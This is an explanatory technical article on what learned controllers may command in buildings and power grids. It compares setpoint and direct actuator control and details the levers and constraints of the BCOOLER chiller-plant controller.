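# The action space of a learned controller: what an AI system may and may not control in buildings and power grids

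## What a learned controller is and what its action space contains

A learned controller is software that runs physical equipment using a model or policy fitted to data. In a building it may decide how cold the cooling water should be, and on a power grid it may decide which line to disconnect. Buildings and grids have long had automatic control, mostly through fixed rules, and a learned controller normally takes over some of the decisions those rules used to make. It can act only through the commands its designers give it. Those commands, with the values each may take, make up its action space. Each dimension of the action space is a lever, such as a temperature target, a pump switch, or the charging power of a battery.

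Most such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trying actions and scoring the results. Others come from model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, call the boundary between the two blurry, and their trial illustrates why. They ran one controller of each type for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Both learned a model of how the house gains and loses heat, and both acted by changing the thermostat's temperature target. Sources disagree on how to classify even well-known systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement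 learning, while Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its algorithm as similar to their own. The label matters little when setting limits on a controller, because either type can change the same settings.

### The control loop

A learned controller repeatedly reads its sensors, chooses a command, sends it, and waits for a fixed interval. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, the interval was five minutes.

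Reinforcement learning models this cycle as a Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the controller's description of the plant at step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the command it sends. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores the step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of $\gamma^t r_t$ over all steps.

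In *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control*, Wang, Willes and colleagues (2023) simulated heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in a single-storey warehouse with three zones: an office, a store for fine goods and a store for bulk goods. The state describes the weather outside and the conditions in each zone. The reward consists of two penalties, one for temperatures outside the comfort range and one for energy use. The action is a whole number from 0 to 9, and each number stands for a set of five thermostat settings. Action 0 heats the office only below 15°C and cools it only above 30°C, while action 9 holds it at 21°C.

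If the software could pick each of the five settings separately from the values in that table, it would have 64,000 combinations to choose from. The table allows only ten. Before training began, whoever wrote the table ruled out every combination in which a zone's heating target is above its cooling target, which nobody would want, but also many sensible ones, such as a warm office next to a cold bulk store.

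The transition function covers everything that happens after the command leaves the software. For Luo and colleagues, that includes the plant, the physical surroundings, the building's demand for cooling and the building management system (BMS), which is the conventional automation that relays commands to the equipment. Their BMS ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. The "action" in the mathematics is therefore the command the software sends, and any valve movement that results is part of the transition.

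The word "Markov" also implies that the present state and action contain all the information there is about what comes next. Sensor readings from a real plant rarely do. Heat stored in a concrete floor, for example, will warm the room tonight whether or not a sensor records it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but keep the word "state", as most applied work does.

### The equipment

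A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building. The water flows through coils, absorbs heat from the indoor air, and returns warmer. A chiller, essentially a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a separate loop of condenser water, and a cooling tower releases it outdoors, mostly by evaporation. Pumps drive both loops. Bigger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, so running them involves choosing how many of each to use as well as how cold to make the water.

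An air handler prepares the air that is supplied to a building's rooms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its standard example a unit that serves six classrooms and an office area at a technical institute in British Columbia. A supply fan draws in a mixture of outdoor air and air returning from the rooms. Three dampers set how much air enters, leaves and recirculates. The mixture passes through a filter and then over a heating coil and a cooling coil, and valves set how much hot or cold water flows through the coils. The air that leaves the unit is called the supply air, and its temperature is the worked example below.

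A substation is a site where power lines, generators and local loads meet. Each connects to a busbar, a heavy shared conductor, through switches and circuit breakers. Opening a breaker takes a line out of service, while moving a line from one busbar to another changes which elements share a connection and therefore which way the power flows. Engineers call such a change a topology action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the controller observes how heavily each line is loaded, how much the generators are producing and can produce, the demand, and the current connections. It may connect or disconnect lines, rearrange connections, or shift output between generators, which grid operators call redispatch. Much of this action space is discrete, because a line is either in service or out of it.

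A battery has simpler controls. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a collection of simulated planning problems, the controller sets two bounded numbers for each battery, its charging power and its discharging power. The difficulty comes from the battery's state of charge, the amount of energy it holds, because a full battery cannot charge and an empty one cannot discharge.

### Layers of control

There are usually other controllers between a learned controller and the equipment. The lowest level is the actuator, the device that physically acts, such as a valve, a damper, a compressor, a breaker, or the inverter that links a battery to the grid. A local loop above it compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts the actuator to close the gap. A supervisory controller above the local loops chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run.

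A learned controller can set the target temperature for supply air while a separate loop operates the valves. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes one such loop in *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36_PR1.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints*, a software version of an industry guideline. The loop computes a signal between −1 and +1 from the difference between the measured and target temperatures. It uses proportional-integral control, which adds a term proportional to the present error to a term that accumulates past errors. The heating valve opens from shut to full as the signal falls from −0.25 to −1, and the cooling valve does the same as the signal rises from 0.25 to +1. Between −0.25 and 0.25, both valves stay shut. Because no signal opens both valves, a learned controller that writes only the setpoint cannot make the coils heat and cool the air at the same time.

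Equipment may also have built-in protection. According to ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, heating systems may come with factory-mounted controls that manage safety devices, switch the system on and off, and adjust its output. The building's automation can work through these controls or drive the heating system directly.

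A learned controller can act at several levels of this stack. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, in which the controller tunes the settings of an existing local loop, replaces that loop, works together with model predictive control, or sits at the top and issues setpoints and schedules. The physical loop is the same in all four, but the authority the software needs differs. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* found articles that never make clear whether the software's output goes straight to an actuator or into the setpoint of a loop, a difference that greatly affects what could go wrong. Luo and colleagues put their software at the top, where it recommended setpoints and equipment switching, and kept the plant's ordinary rules as a fallback controller that could take over again.

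### Four nested sets

Commands to a plant form four nested sets. The largest contains every command the equipment can physically carry out. The second contains the commands that can be sent through the exposed points, which are the places where the plant's interface lets outside software write a value. The third, the permitted set, contains the commands among these that the owner or operator allows. The fourth, the feasible set, contains the permitted commands that the plant's current state also allows.

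This example of an air handler uses invented numbers to show how much each step can remove from the action space. The controller can change the supply-air setpoint, which is now 14°C.

| Set | Supply-air setpoint | What fixes the range |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | 8–30°C | Coils, fan and water temperatures |
| Exposed | 10–25°C | The values the BMS accepts from outside |
| Permitted | 12–18°C | The operator's written limits |
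| Feasible at this step | 13–15°C | A limit of 1°C change per step |

The numbers are invented but plausible. ASHRAE's *Air Handling and Distribution* gives about 55°F (13°C) as the traditional supply temperature, and perhaps as low as 44°F (7°C) for systems designed around very cold air. The permitted range is the same as the default range in the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory software. When rooms need more cooling, that software lowers the upper limit on the setpoint by at most 0.6°C in any two-minute interval.

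The 12°C and 18°C limits are there for efficiency rather than safety. According to the laboratory's notes, too low a minimum makes the chiller plant less efficient, and going above 18°C tends to waste fan energy, because warmer air cools less and the fan must move more of it. The range applies to normal occupied hours. For morning warm-up, the same software sets 35°C, well above what the illustrative unit could reach. A permitted set can therefore depend on the operating mode as much as on the machine.

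How does a policy stay inside such a range? A common device, used in *SafeOR-Gym*, is to let the policy produce a number $z$ between −1 and 1 and then stretch it to fit:

$$a = a_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(z+1)(a_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

With the example's permitted range, −1 becomes 12°C, 0 becomes 15°C and +1 becomes 18°C, so no output corresponds to 19°C. Enforcing the limit on change per step takes a further operation. An output of 0.5 gives 16.5°C, which is permitted but not feasible, so the software must cut it back to 15°C or choose again.

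The exposed points are the easiest boundary to overlook, because nobody may have chosen them with a learned controller in mind. In BOPTEST, a simulation framework for comparing building controllers, the choice is explicit. *Reference Test Case Development*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), describes markers that a modeller attaches to each signal an outside controller may overwrite, whether a supervisory setpoint or the input to an actuator. Real houses expose fewer signals. The reinforcement-learning software of Mulayim and colleagues computed its actions as electric heating power but could change only the thermostat setpoint, so it had to convert power into a setpoint. They list the mismatch between modelled and true action spaces among the difficulties of the method.

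Real interfaces do not always nest as neatly as the table. A BMS may accept a target that the equipment cannot reach, and the local loop then keeps accumulating error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated one such case, in which a heating loop stayed active overnight while the plant was off. After the restart, the room overshot its target by more than 6°C.

At the innermost boundary the state of the plant does most of the work. On the grid of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, only a small subset of actions is feasible at any step. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025), which deals with batteries on a power network, defines the set by equations and inequalities that both contain the current state. In a simplified notation:

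$$F_t = \{\,a : h(s_t,a)=0,\; g(s_t,a)\le 0\,\}$$

Here $h$ contains the constraints on what must balance exactly, such as power supplied and consumed and the change in each battery's charge, and $g$ contains the constraints on what must stay under a limit, such as voltages and line flows. The set $F_t$ can become empty. When this happened in Luo and colleagues' system, the agent returned control to the plant's ordinary rules.

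### Limits on commands and limits on consequences

Luo and colleagues write the controller's whole task as one constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The controller should maximize its reward while respecting two kinds of constraint. An action constraint sets the bounds $x$ and $y$ on the command itself. An observation constraint uses the function $c$ to convert a sequence of later measurements, up to a horizon $T_c$, into one number that must not exceed $u$. For the air handler, an action constraint could require a setpoint between 13 and 15°C at this step, and an observation constraint could require the warmest classroom to stay at or below 26°C for the next hour.

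Software can guarantee the action constraint because each command is a number that can be checked before it is sent. The program compares the number with the bounds and blocks any command that falls outside them, regardless of how good the policy is.

The classroom temperature does not exist yet. A standard simplified equation for a room, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use, shows what it will depend on:

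$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{R} + Q_{\text{hvac}} + Q_{\text{people}} + Q_{\text{sun}}$$

$C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, $R$ is the resistance of its walls and windows to heat flow, and each $Q$ is a flow of heat into the room (the people term includes lights and appliances). The controller influences only $Q_{\text{hvac}}$, and only indirectly, through a local loop. Suppose twenty people walk in for a meeting, bringing about 2 kilowatts of body heat, and $C$ is 1 kilowatt-hour per degree. With the other terms in balance and no extra cooling, the room warms by 2°C in an hour. The controller can keep the room within the 26°C limit only by predicting this warming, and the prediction can be wrong if the model is poor or the meeting was not in anyone's calendar.

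Luo and colleagues treated their action constraints as limits the agent must never break. They tolerated small violations of their other constraints because they found it impossible to guarantee limits on future observations.

Observation constraints can be strict. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid control, distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every moment, from cumulative ones, which cap the total violation over a period. According to the paper, instantaneous constraints describe power systems better, since generator limits must always hold and no part of the grid may become islanded, but cumulative ones are often easier for learning algorithms to accommodate. Even when the limit on a line's flow is strict, a controller has to predict whether a switching action will respect it, because physics determines the flow after the switching.

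The guarantee on commands covers only what the software sends, not how the equipment responds. A setpoint of 14°C sent to an air handler with a stuck valve is compliant, even though the air may come out at 20°C.

The central question about an action space is therefore which risks are removed by limiting the levers and which remain. The illustrative controller can never set the air to 25°C in July, but it can raise the temperature from 14 to 18°C in four permitted steps and keep it there through a hot afternoon while the classrooms overheat. Mulayim and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in a house that was too cool rather than too hot. Their reinforcement-learning controller could change only an ordinary thermostat setting, which any occupant could have changed by hand, and it kept the house cool enough to draw three reports of discomfort in a month.

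## Setpoints or direct control of equipment

Designers of an action space first choose the layer at which the learned controller acts. It can write setpoints and let the existing local loops control the equipment, or it can command the valves, fans, dampers and compressors directly.

### One request for cooling, two paths

Suppose the classrooms served by the air handler in the earlier example are getting warm, and the learned controller calls for more cooling. On the first path it lowers the supply-air setpoint from 14°C to 13°C. The air is still at 14°C, so the local loop now has an error of 1°C to remove, and it calculates how far to open the cooling valve. The textbook rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

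$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e(t)$ is the measured temperature minus the target and $u(t)$ is the valve opening. An engineer chooses the three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, when setting up the loop.

If $K_p$ is 20 percentage points per degree, the proportional term opens the valve by 20 points for an error of 1°C. But the opening shrinks as the air cools, so the air tends to settle short of the target, where the remaining error keeps the valve just open enough to hold that temperature. When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated room after a 3°C drop in outdoor temperature, proportional control alone left the room permanently a third of a degree off its target. The integral term removes this offset by moving the valve for as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which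 damps overshoot. Most heating and cooling equipment is too slow for this to help much, and technicians normally leave the term out, so many "PID" loops in buildings are really PI loops.

Under direct control, the learned controller sends the valve position itself, say 60% open. Nothing compares the measured temperature with a setpoint, so the valve stays at 60% until the next command. If the chilled water arrives colder than expected in the meantime, the supply air gets colder too. Direct commands to a compressor work the same way. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated heat pump whose controller picks a number between 0 and 1 for how hard the compressor should run and keeps that setting for 15 minutes.

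Direct control therefore makes the learned policy responsible for regulation as well as strategy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the reward must then convey everything the error signal used to convey.

### What each path gives up

A direct command reaches the equipment sooner than a setpoint because it bypasses the local control loop, but the time saved is rarely worth much in a building. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, tried sending commands as often as every five minutes and saw no substantial gain over sending them every half hour. They kept the longer interval, partly because frequent commands can start and stop the compressor too often and wear it out. A local loop also corrects for disturbances many times between supervisory commands. A controller that drives the valve directly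 every half hour leaves those disturbances uncorrected for up to half an hour.

Direct control also removes any protection built into the local loop. The Berkeley loop described earlier cannot open the heating and cooling valves together, but a policy that writes both positions can, unless someone adds a rule against it. Designers have to rebuild such protections themselves, as Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) do in *From Data to Valves*. Their controller sets chilled-water valves in hotels, a job that normally belongs to a PI loop. Every command passes through fixed code that lets the valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, and a second rule stops it from moving again too soon. They also keep a conventional rule-based chain as a fallback. So far they have run the controller only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the software logs its commands but nobody executes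 them. The design is careful, but they have not yet shown that it affects comfort or energy use.

Exploration is the third problem, because a reinforcement learner will try some bad actions in an occupied building. Goldfeder and Sipple (2024), in *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training*, call training from scratch on a real building "inefficient, dangerous, impracticable, and likely impossible", even for a controller that writes only setpoints. The usual alternatives are to train on a simulator or on the building's own records, but records can mislead a controller that drives valves. Ali and colleagues' first version learned a model of each unit from the BMS logs. In those logs, open valves coincide with hot rooms because the PI loop opens the valves to cool them. On some units the model reproduced this correlation and missed the cooling that the open valve causes.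 The second version abandons the model and learns from recorded transitions, with a penalty for straying far from the policy already in place.

A bad command can also do more damage under direct control. If a setpoint is poor, the air is the wrong temperature, but the local loop still adjusts the valve properly to reach it. A poor direct command acts on the equipment itself. In simulations reported in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025), one controller sometimes opened the outdoor-air damper fully on hot days, and the office reached about 25°C against a target of 22.2°C. Lost messages matter more too. Manjavacas and colleagues controlled underfloor heating valves through wireless relays, which in ordinary homes sit inside metal enclosures that weaken the signal. When a relay dropped off the network, its valve could stay in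 the old position until the next half-hourly command. By contrast, a local loop that misses a new setpoint keeps regulating to the previous one.

A poorly chosen setpoint can cause harm even when every control loop below it works properly. Guo and colleagues tested a controller on real equipment, and on one hot day it left the chilled-water setpoint too high to cool the room. A separate safety program lowered the setpoint after an hour.

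### The comparison on BOPTEST

It is hard to tell which layer works better from tests in real buildings, because the weather and the occupants' behavior differ from one test to the next. The simulation framework BOPTEST avoids this by testing every controller on the same virtual building, with the same weather, internal heat and occupants. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025) uses BOPTEST's hydronic heat pump case because much earlier work used it.

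The BOPTEST case is a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a family of five and no cooling. A 15-kilowatt heat pump warms water that circulates under the floor. BOPTEST supplies a PI controller that adjusts the compressor to track a room-temperature setpoint. A learned controller can therefore either choose that setpoint or control the compressor directly.

*Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025), a conference paper from Coventry University, compares setpoints with direct control using three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Deep Q-network (DQN) scores every action on a fixed list and takes the best, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) adjust the policy directly. The researchers trained each algorithm once to write setpoints and once to drive the actuators, both in the heat pump case and in a second case with an air system. Both cases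 had a constant electricity price, and the baseline was a conventional PI controller.

| | Agent writes setpoints | Agent drives actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in discomfort | More than 99% | More than 80% |
| Increase in energy cost | 4.8–5.0% | 1.8–3.2% |

The setpoint agents also needed 48–79% fewer training steps. Over the 14-day test, the standard deviation of the actuator commands was 38% lower with these agents.

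Both designs used extra energy to improve comfort. Direct control used less extra energy but also improved comfort less. The gap in comfort may be larger than it looks, because a 99% cut leaves 1% of the original discomfort, while an 80% cut leaves 20%. How much that matters to an occupant depends on how uncomfortable the baseline was.

The difference in energy cost is weak evidence about the control layer, because the two kinds of agent ended up at different levels of comfort. Liebeskind and colleagues measured how much that matters on the same heat pump case, driving the compressor directly with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and with model predictive control, and varying how heavily each one penalized discomfort. At the heaviest penalty in their main range, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the penalty with a strict comfort limit changed energy use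 by 7–33%. A gap of two or three percentage points between Coventry's agents could therefore come entirely from how each one traded comfort against cost. The results on training effort and steadiness favour setpoints, and are harder to explain by differences in comfort.

### Evidence that points elsewhere

Manjavacas and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulated two-storey house with Stockholm's climate. The first version of their controller chose only the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump, between 25 and 45°C, while a proportional rule in the simulator handled the valves. The second chose only the valve positions, with the water fixed at 35°C. The third chose both. They trained four algorithms on each version, and these are the results for the one with the highest reward in each:

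| Levers | Mean comfort violation | Mean power |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature only | 0.32°C | 317 W |
| Valves only | 0.39°C | 336 W |
| Both | 0.30°C | 343 W |

Full control used about 8% more power than the water setpoint alone and improved comfort by 0.02°C. Both differences are small compared with the spread within each result, so the two are best treated as a tie. The versions that controlled more variables took longer to train.

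The researchers chose full control anyway, for two reasons. They wanted to see what a learned controller could do with as much authority as possible. They also did not expect to find an equivalent in the real building of the simulator's valve rule, which had done well in the first version. This qualifies the Coventry result, which assumes a good local loop, because a controller that writes only setpoints depends on that loop to carry them out.

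They then ran the full version in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It kept the water near 34°C, and most of the valves stayed open most of the time. The rooms stayed mostly within the comfort limits, although sunshine warmed some of them above the upper limit. A fixed water temperature might have done as well in such mild weather, but the field trial had no conventional controller for comparison.

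*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) provides more favourable evidence for direct control. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that a PPO agent running a simulated air handler held temperatures more steadily and used energy more efficiently than either a tuned PID loop or an on/off thermostat. Neither baseline was a learned controller writing setpoints, so the study is evidence that learning can outperform fixed rules in simulation, but it does not show whether the agent needed direct access to do so.

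### Discrete and continuous levers

A discrete action takes values from a list, while a continuous one can take any value in a range. Sometimes the equipment determines which is possible. The policy of Manjavacas and colleagues produced valve openings anywhere between 0 and 1, but the physical valves could only be open or shut. For a damper or a water temperature, the designer can choose either type, and that choice is linked to the choice of algorithm.

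DQN has to score every combination of lever values before it can pick one. If lever $i$ has $n_i$ values, the number of combinations is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

Guo and colleagues gave their simulated DQN controller four fan speeds, four damper positions and three chilled-water temperatures, which makes 48 combinations. Ten values for each setting would have made 1,000. Their alternative, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses a neural network that outputs the value of each setting directly, so three continuous settings need only three outputs.

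The DQN and DDPG controllers were both trained on Berkeley weather from July 2023 and tested on weather from August. DQN's reward swung widely for the first 300 rounds of training, and the controller never reached the best strategy, while DDPG found a good one in fewer than 40 rounds. In the test month, DQN used 74% more energy than DDPG. Humidity exceeded the 60% limit 17.4% of the time with DQN and 6.5% of the time with DDPG.

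Coarse steps explain part of this. The damper could open only to 20%, 47%, 73% or 100%, so if 60% was best, DQN had to choose a position that was too low or too high, or switch between the two. Engineers call this switching hunting, and it can make the system less stable. A badly chosen list of settings can also waste energy all day. Guo and colleagues describe an oversized fan whose best speed is between 10% and 30%. If a software engineer who does not know this offers 10%, 40%, 70% and 100%, the controller will run the fan at 40% to keep people comfortable.

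Coarse steps alone do not explain the 74%. DQN often held the chilled water at 5°C, which makes a chiller inefficient, because it had not learned to use the better options on its list, 10°C and 15°C. Guo and colleagues attribute this too to the size of the list, since DQN has to estimate a value for every combination, and a finer grid would make the problem worse. The comparison also involves two different algorithms in one simulated office, and DDPG was allowed faster fan speeds during the day. It supports continuous control of quantities such as temperature and airflow, but does not show how large the benefit would be in general.

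One safety advantage of a short list is that an engineer can read through 48 commands and remove the bad ones before training starts. A continuous range contains too many commands to review this way, so its safety depends on the bounds and any checks the designer adds. Guo and colleagues based their bounds on the equipment's design. During occupied hours the damper could not close below 20%, and the fan could not drop below 10%, so the controller could not switch the fan off while the chiller was running.

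### How much to expose

In Google's Smart Buildings Control Suite, which Goldfeder and Sipple describe, a controller changes setpoints and the devices' own control loops stay in place. An action is a fixed-length list of new setpoint values, such as the temperature of the water the boiler should supply. The software requests each change, and the building's interface reports whether it succeeded. The suite contains six years of records from three office buildings in California, the largest with three floors and about 118,000 square feet, and a simulator for each building. The data list all the sensors and setpoints of every device, including air handlers, air conditioners, hot-water systems and the variable-air-volume (VAV) boxes that regulate airflow to each zone.

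Goldfeder and Sipple chose a correspondingly simple simulator over a detailed model so that an engineer could set up a new building in hours. The simulator divides the floor plan into a grid, calculates how heat spreads from cell to cell, and adds or removes heat at the cells that contain air outlets. Goldfeder and Sipple then adjust its physical parameters until it matches the recorded data. *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (2025) uses the simulator of one of the three buildings to compare DDPG with another algorithm for controls that take continuous values, in different seasons.

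*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), another set of simulated buildings, lets a controller adjust much more. Each air handler has an on/off command and three setpoints: supply-air temperature, duct pressure and the share of air to recirculate. The hot-water system has an on/off command and two setpoints. Each zone adds the positions of a damper and a reheat valve, which warms the air just before it enters the room. A building with two air handlers and 50 zones would have three on/off controls and 108 continuous ones, 100 of which directly command dampers and valves.

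Those 100 controls are the best argument for going below the setpoint layer. An air handler sends air at a single temperature to all of its zones, so in these simulated buildings only the dampers and reheat valves can adjust one room separately from the others. But they also let the controller cut costs by not ventilating. The simulator therefore keeps every damper at least 10% open, limits recirculation to 70%, and enforces a minimum duct pressure whenever an air handler is running. Ali and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their hotels by not rewarding the controller for using less energy than its target, since it could have earned that reward by shutting a valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable.

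The best field evidence on whether the extra controls save energy comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested a small DQN controller between August and October 2023 in a laboratory room fitted out as an office. They fixed the room-temperature setpoint to see what coordinating the equipment could save by itself. They had planned to use three controls but found the training too difficult, so they limited the controller to four combinations, each pairing one of two damper positions with one of two chilled-water setpoints. On mild days, the controller used an estimated 16.8% less energy than the baseline, largely by opening the damper to let in cool outdoor air and by running the chiller at a warmer, more efficient temperature.

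Controlling one device directly and adjusting one setpoint produced a substantial saving of 16.8%. But the baseline never opened the damper beyond 20%, and many conventional systems already use a simple rule to open theirs wider in cool weather. The saving would probably be smaller against a baseline with that rule. The learned controller also ran for only nine days and saved almost nothing on the hot ones.

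The case for full direct control is weaker still, because none of the comparisons between layers took place in a real building. In the Coventry study's simulations, controlling the actuators directly raised energy costs less than writing setpoints did, but comfort was lower. Manjavacas and colleagues, also in simulation, found no clear benefit from letting the controller operate the valves as well. The drawbacks are better established, since direct control takes more training and its safeguards have to be rebuilt. On this evidence, setpoints are the sensible default wherever the local loops work. Direct control is worth considering where there is no adequate local loop, or where the controller needs to change something that no setpoint governs, such as the airflow to a single room.

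Owners often cannot choose between setpoints and direct control. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home trial that used only setpoints because the researchers had no access to the heat pump manufacturer's internal control logic. Large plants usually allow more control. In the chiller-plant trials, the software controlled twelve variables, a mix of setpoints and decisions about which machines to run.

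## The levers and limits of a chiller-plant controller

Luo and colleagues published the range of each of those twelve variables and described the trouble they had limiting them. DeepMind and Google tested their controller, BCOOLER, at two plants with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER is now an old example. The published results include a test from July to November 2021, and the paper appeared in 2022.

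### The twelve levers

The list below is for one of the two plants, which had available up to three chillers, three cooling towers and three pumps on each water loop.

| Lever | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three levers) | 40–52°F each (4.4–11.1°C) |
| Chillers running in mechanical cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F (4.4–37.8°C) |
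| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute (44–341 L/s) |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Chilled-water differential pressure | 12.5–20 psi (86–138 kPa) |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Chillers running in free cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Free-cooling water temperature | 42–52°F (5.6–11.1°C) |

Seven levers are continuous and five are counts of machines. The differential pressure is the pressure difference that the chilled-water pumps maintain between the supply and return pipes. Raising it pushes more water through the building's coils. None of the levers drives a valve or a compressor directly. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated plant that several members of the same team built. In the simulated plant, the software recommends a temperature for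 the water leaving the chiller, and a PID loop adjusts the compressor speed to reach it.

The plant cannot always reach every value in a lever's range. The cooling-tower lever goes down to 40°F, but evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In simplified form, the formula that Chervonyi and colleagues use for the water leaving a tower is

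$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}} - (T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{wb}})(1 - e^{-k})$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the water entering the tower, $T_{\text{wb}}$ is the wet-bulb temperature, and $k$ depends on the speeds of the fans and pumps. Suppose water enters at 85°F when the wet-bulb temperature is 65°F. It leaves at about 72°F if $k$ is 1 and at about 68°F if $k$ is 2. No value of $k$ brings it below 65°F, so on that day the tower cannot reach any target between 40 and 65°F, although all of them are in range.

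The levers also affect one another. Colder condenser water reduces the power the chillers use, but the tower fans must run faster to produce it, and a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. The plant's conventional rules kept the condenser-water setpoint constant. BCOOLER chose a lower setpoint on average, and the plant's total power tended to be lower when it did.

Warmer chilled water involves a similar trade-off. In one of the simulated plants in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* (2026), each extra degree Celsius made the chiller about 3% more efficient, but the coil then needed more water. Above about 8°C, the pump was at full speed and the plant could no longer keep the supply air cold enough. BCOOLER's range goes up to 11.1°C. Whether that is too warm depends on the coils, the pumps and the settings of the other levers at the time, so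 a separate range for each lever is not enough to define the permitted set.

Each continuous lever had a step size, and BCOOLER could change the lever only by a whole number of steps, up to a maximum change. Luo and colleagues do not publish the step sizes or the maximum changes. If the step were 0.5°F, for example, each chiller temperature would have 25 possible settings.

### From seven million combinations to 100,000

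Even a coarse version of this action space is large. If each continuous lever has four candidate values, the number of combinations is

$$4^7 \times (4\times3\times3\times3\times4) = 16{,}384 \times 432 = 7{,}077{,}888$$

The numbers in brackets are the options for the five machine counts. Luo and colleagues put the total number of combinations on the order of 10 million. With ten values per continuous lever, it would be 4.3 billion. BCOOLER uses neural networks to score individual combinations, and it had to decide within a minute in each five-minute cycle.

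The action constraints make this search manageable. The program builds each combination one lever at a time and drops it as soon as it breaks a limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant must run at least as many condenser pumps as chillers. Three of the twelve pairings of chillers and pumps break this rule, and dropping them early removes about 1.8 million combinations, a quarter of the full list. With the real constraints, roughly 100,000 combinations remained, or 1.4% of the total. When more than that remained, the program discarded some at random. It then removed the combinations that BCOOLER's model predicted would break an observation constraint.

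Within each range, the program sampled most candidate values close to the present setting and a few further away, to allow fine adjustments and an occasional larger one. Most of the 100,000 candidates were therefore small variations on the plant's current settings, and BCOOLER might need several cycles to reach a very different setting.

### The facility configuration

A file called the facility configuration defined the controller's task at each plant. It listed the sensors the controller could read, the levers it could use, the quantity it should minimize, and the constraints. Both plants used the same algorithm, so most decisions about what the controller could do at each site were made in this file.

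Every constraint in the file is an inequality, such as a maximum of 42°F for the setpoint of chiller 1 (an action constraint) or a maximum of 45°F at a certain temperature sensor over the next 15 minutes (an observation constraint). BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Unlike Google's earlier data-centre controller, it could choose how many chillers or pumps to run, and Luo and colleagues report that these added levers brought significantly more constraints.

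Some of the inequalities were hard to write. The paper gives this example:

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\!\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

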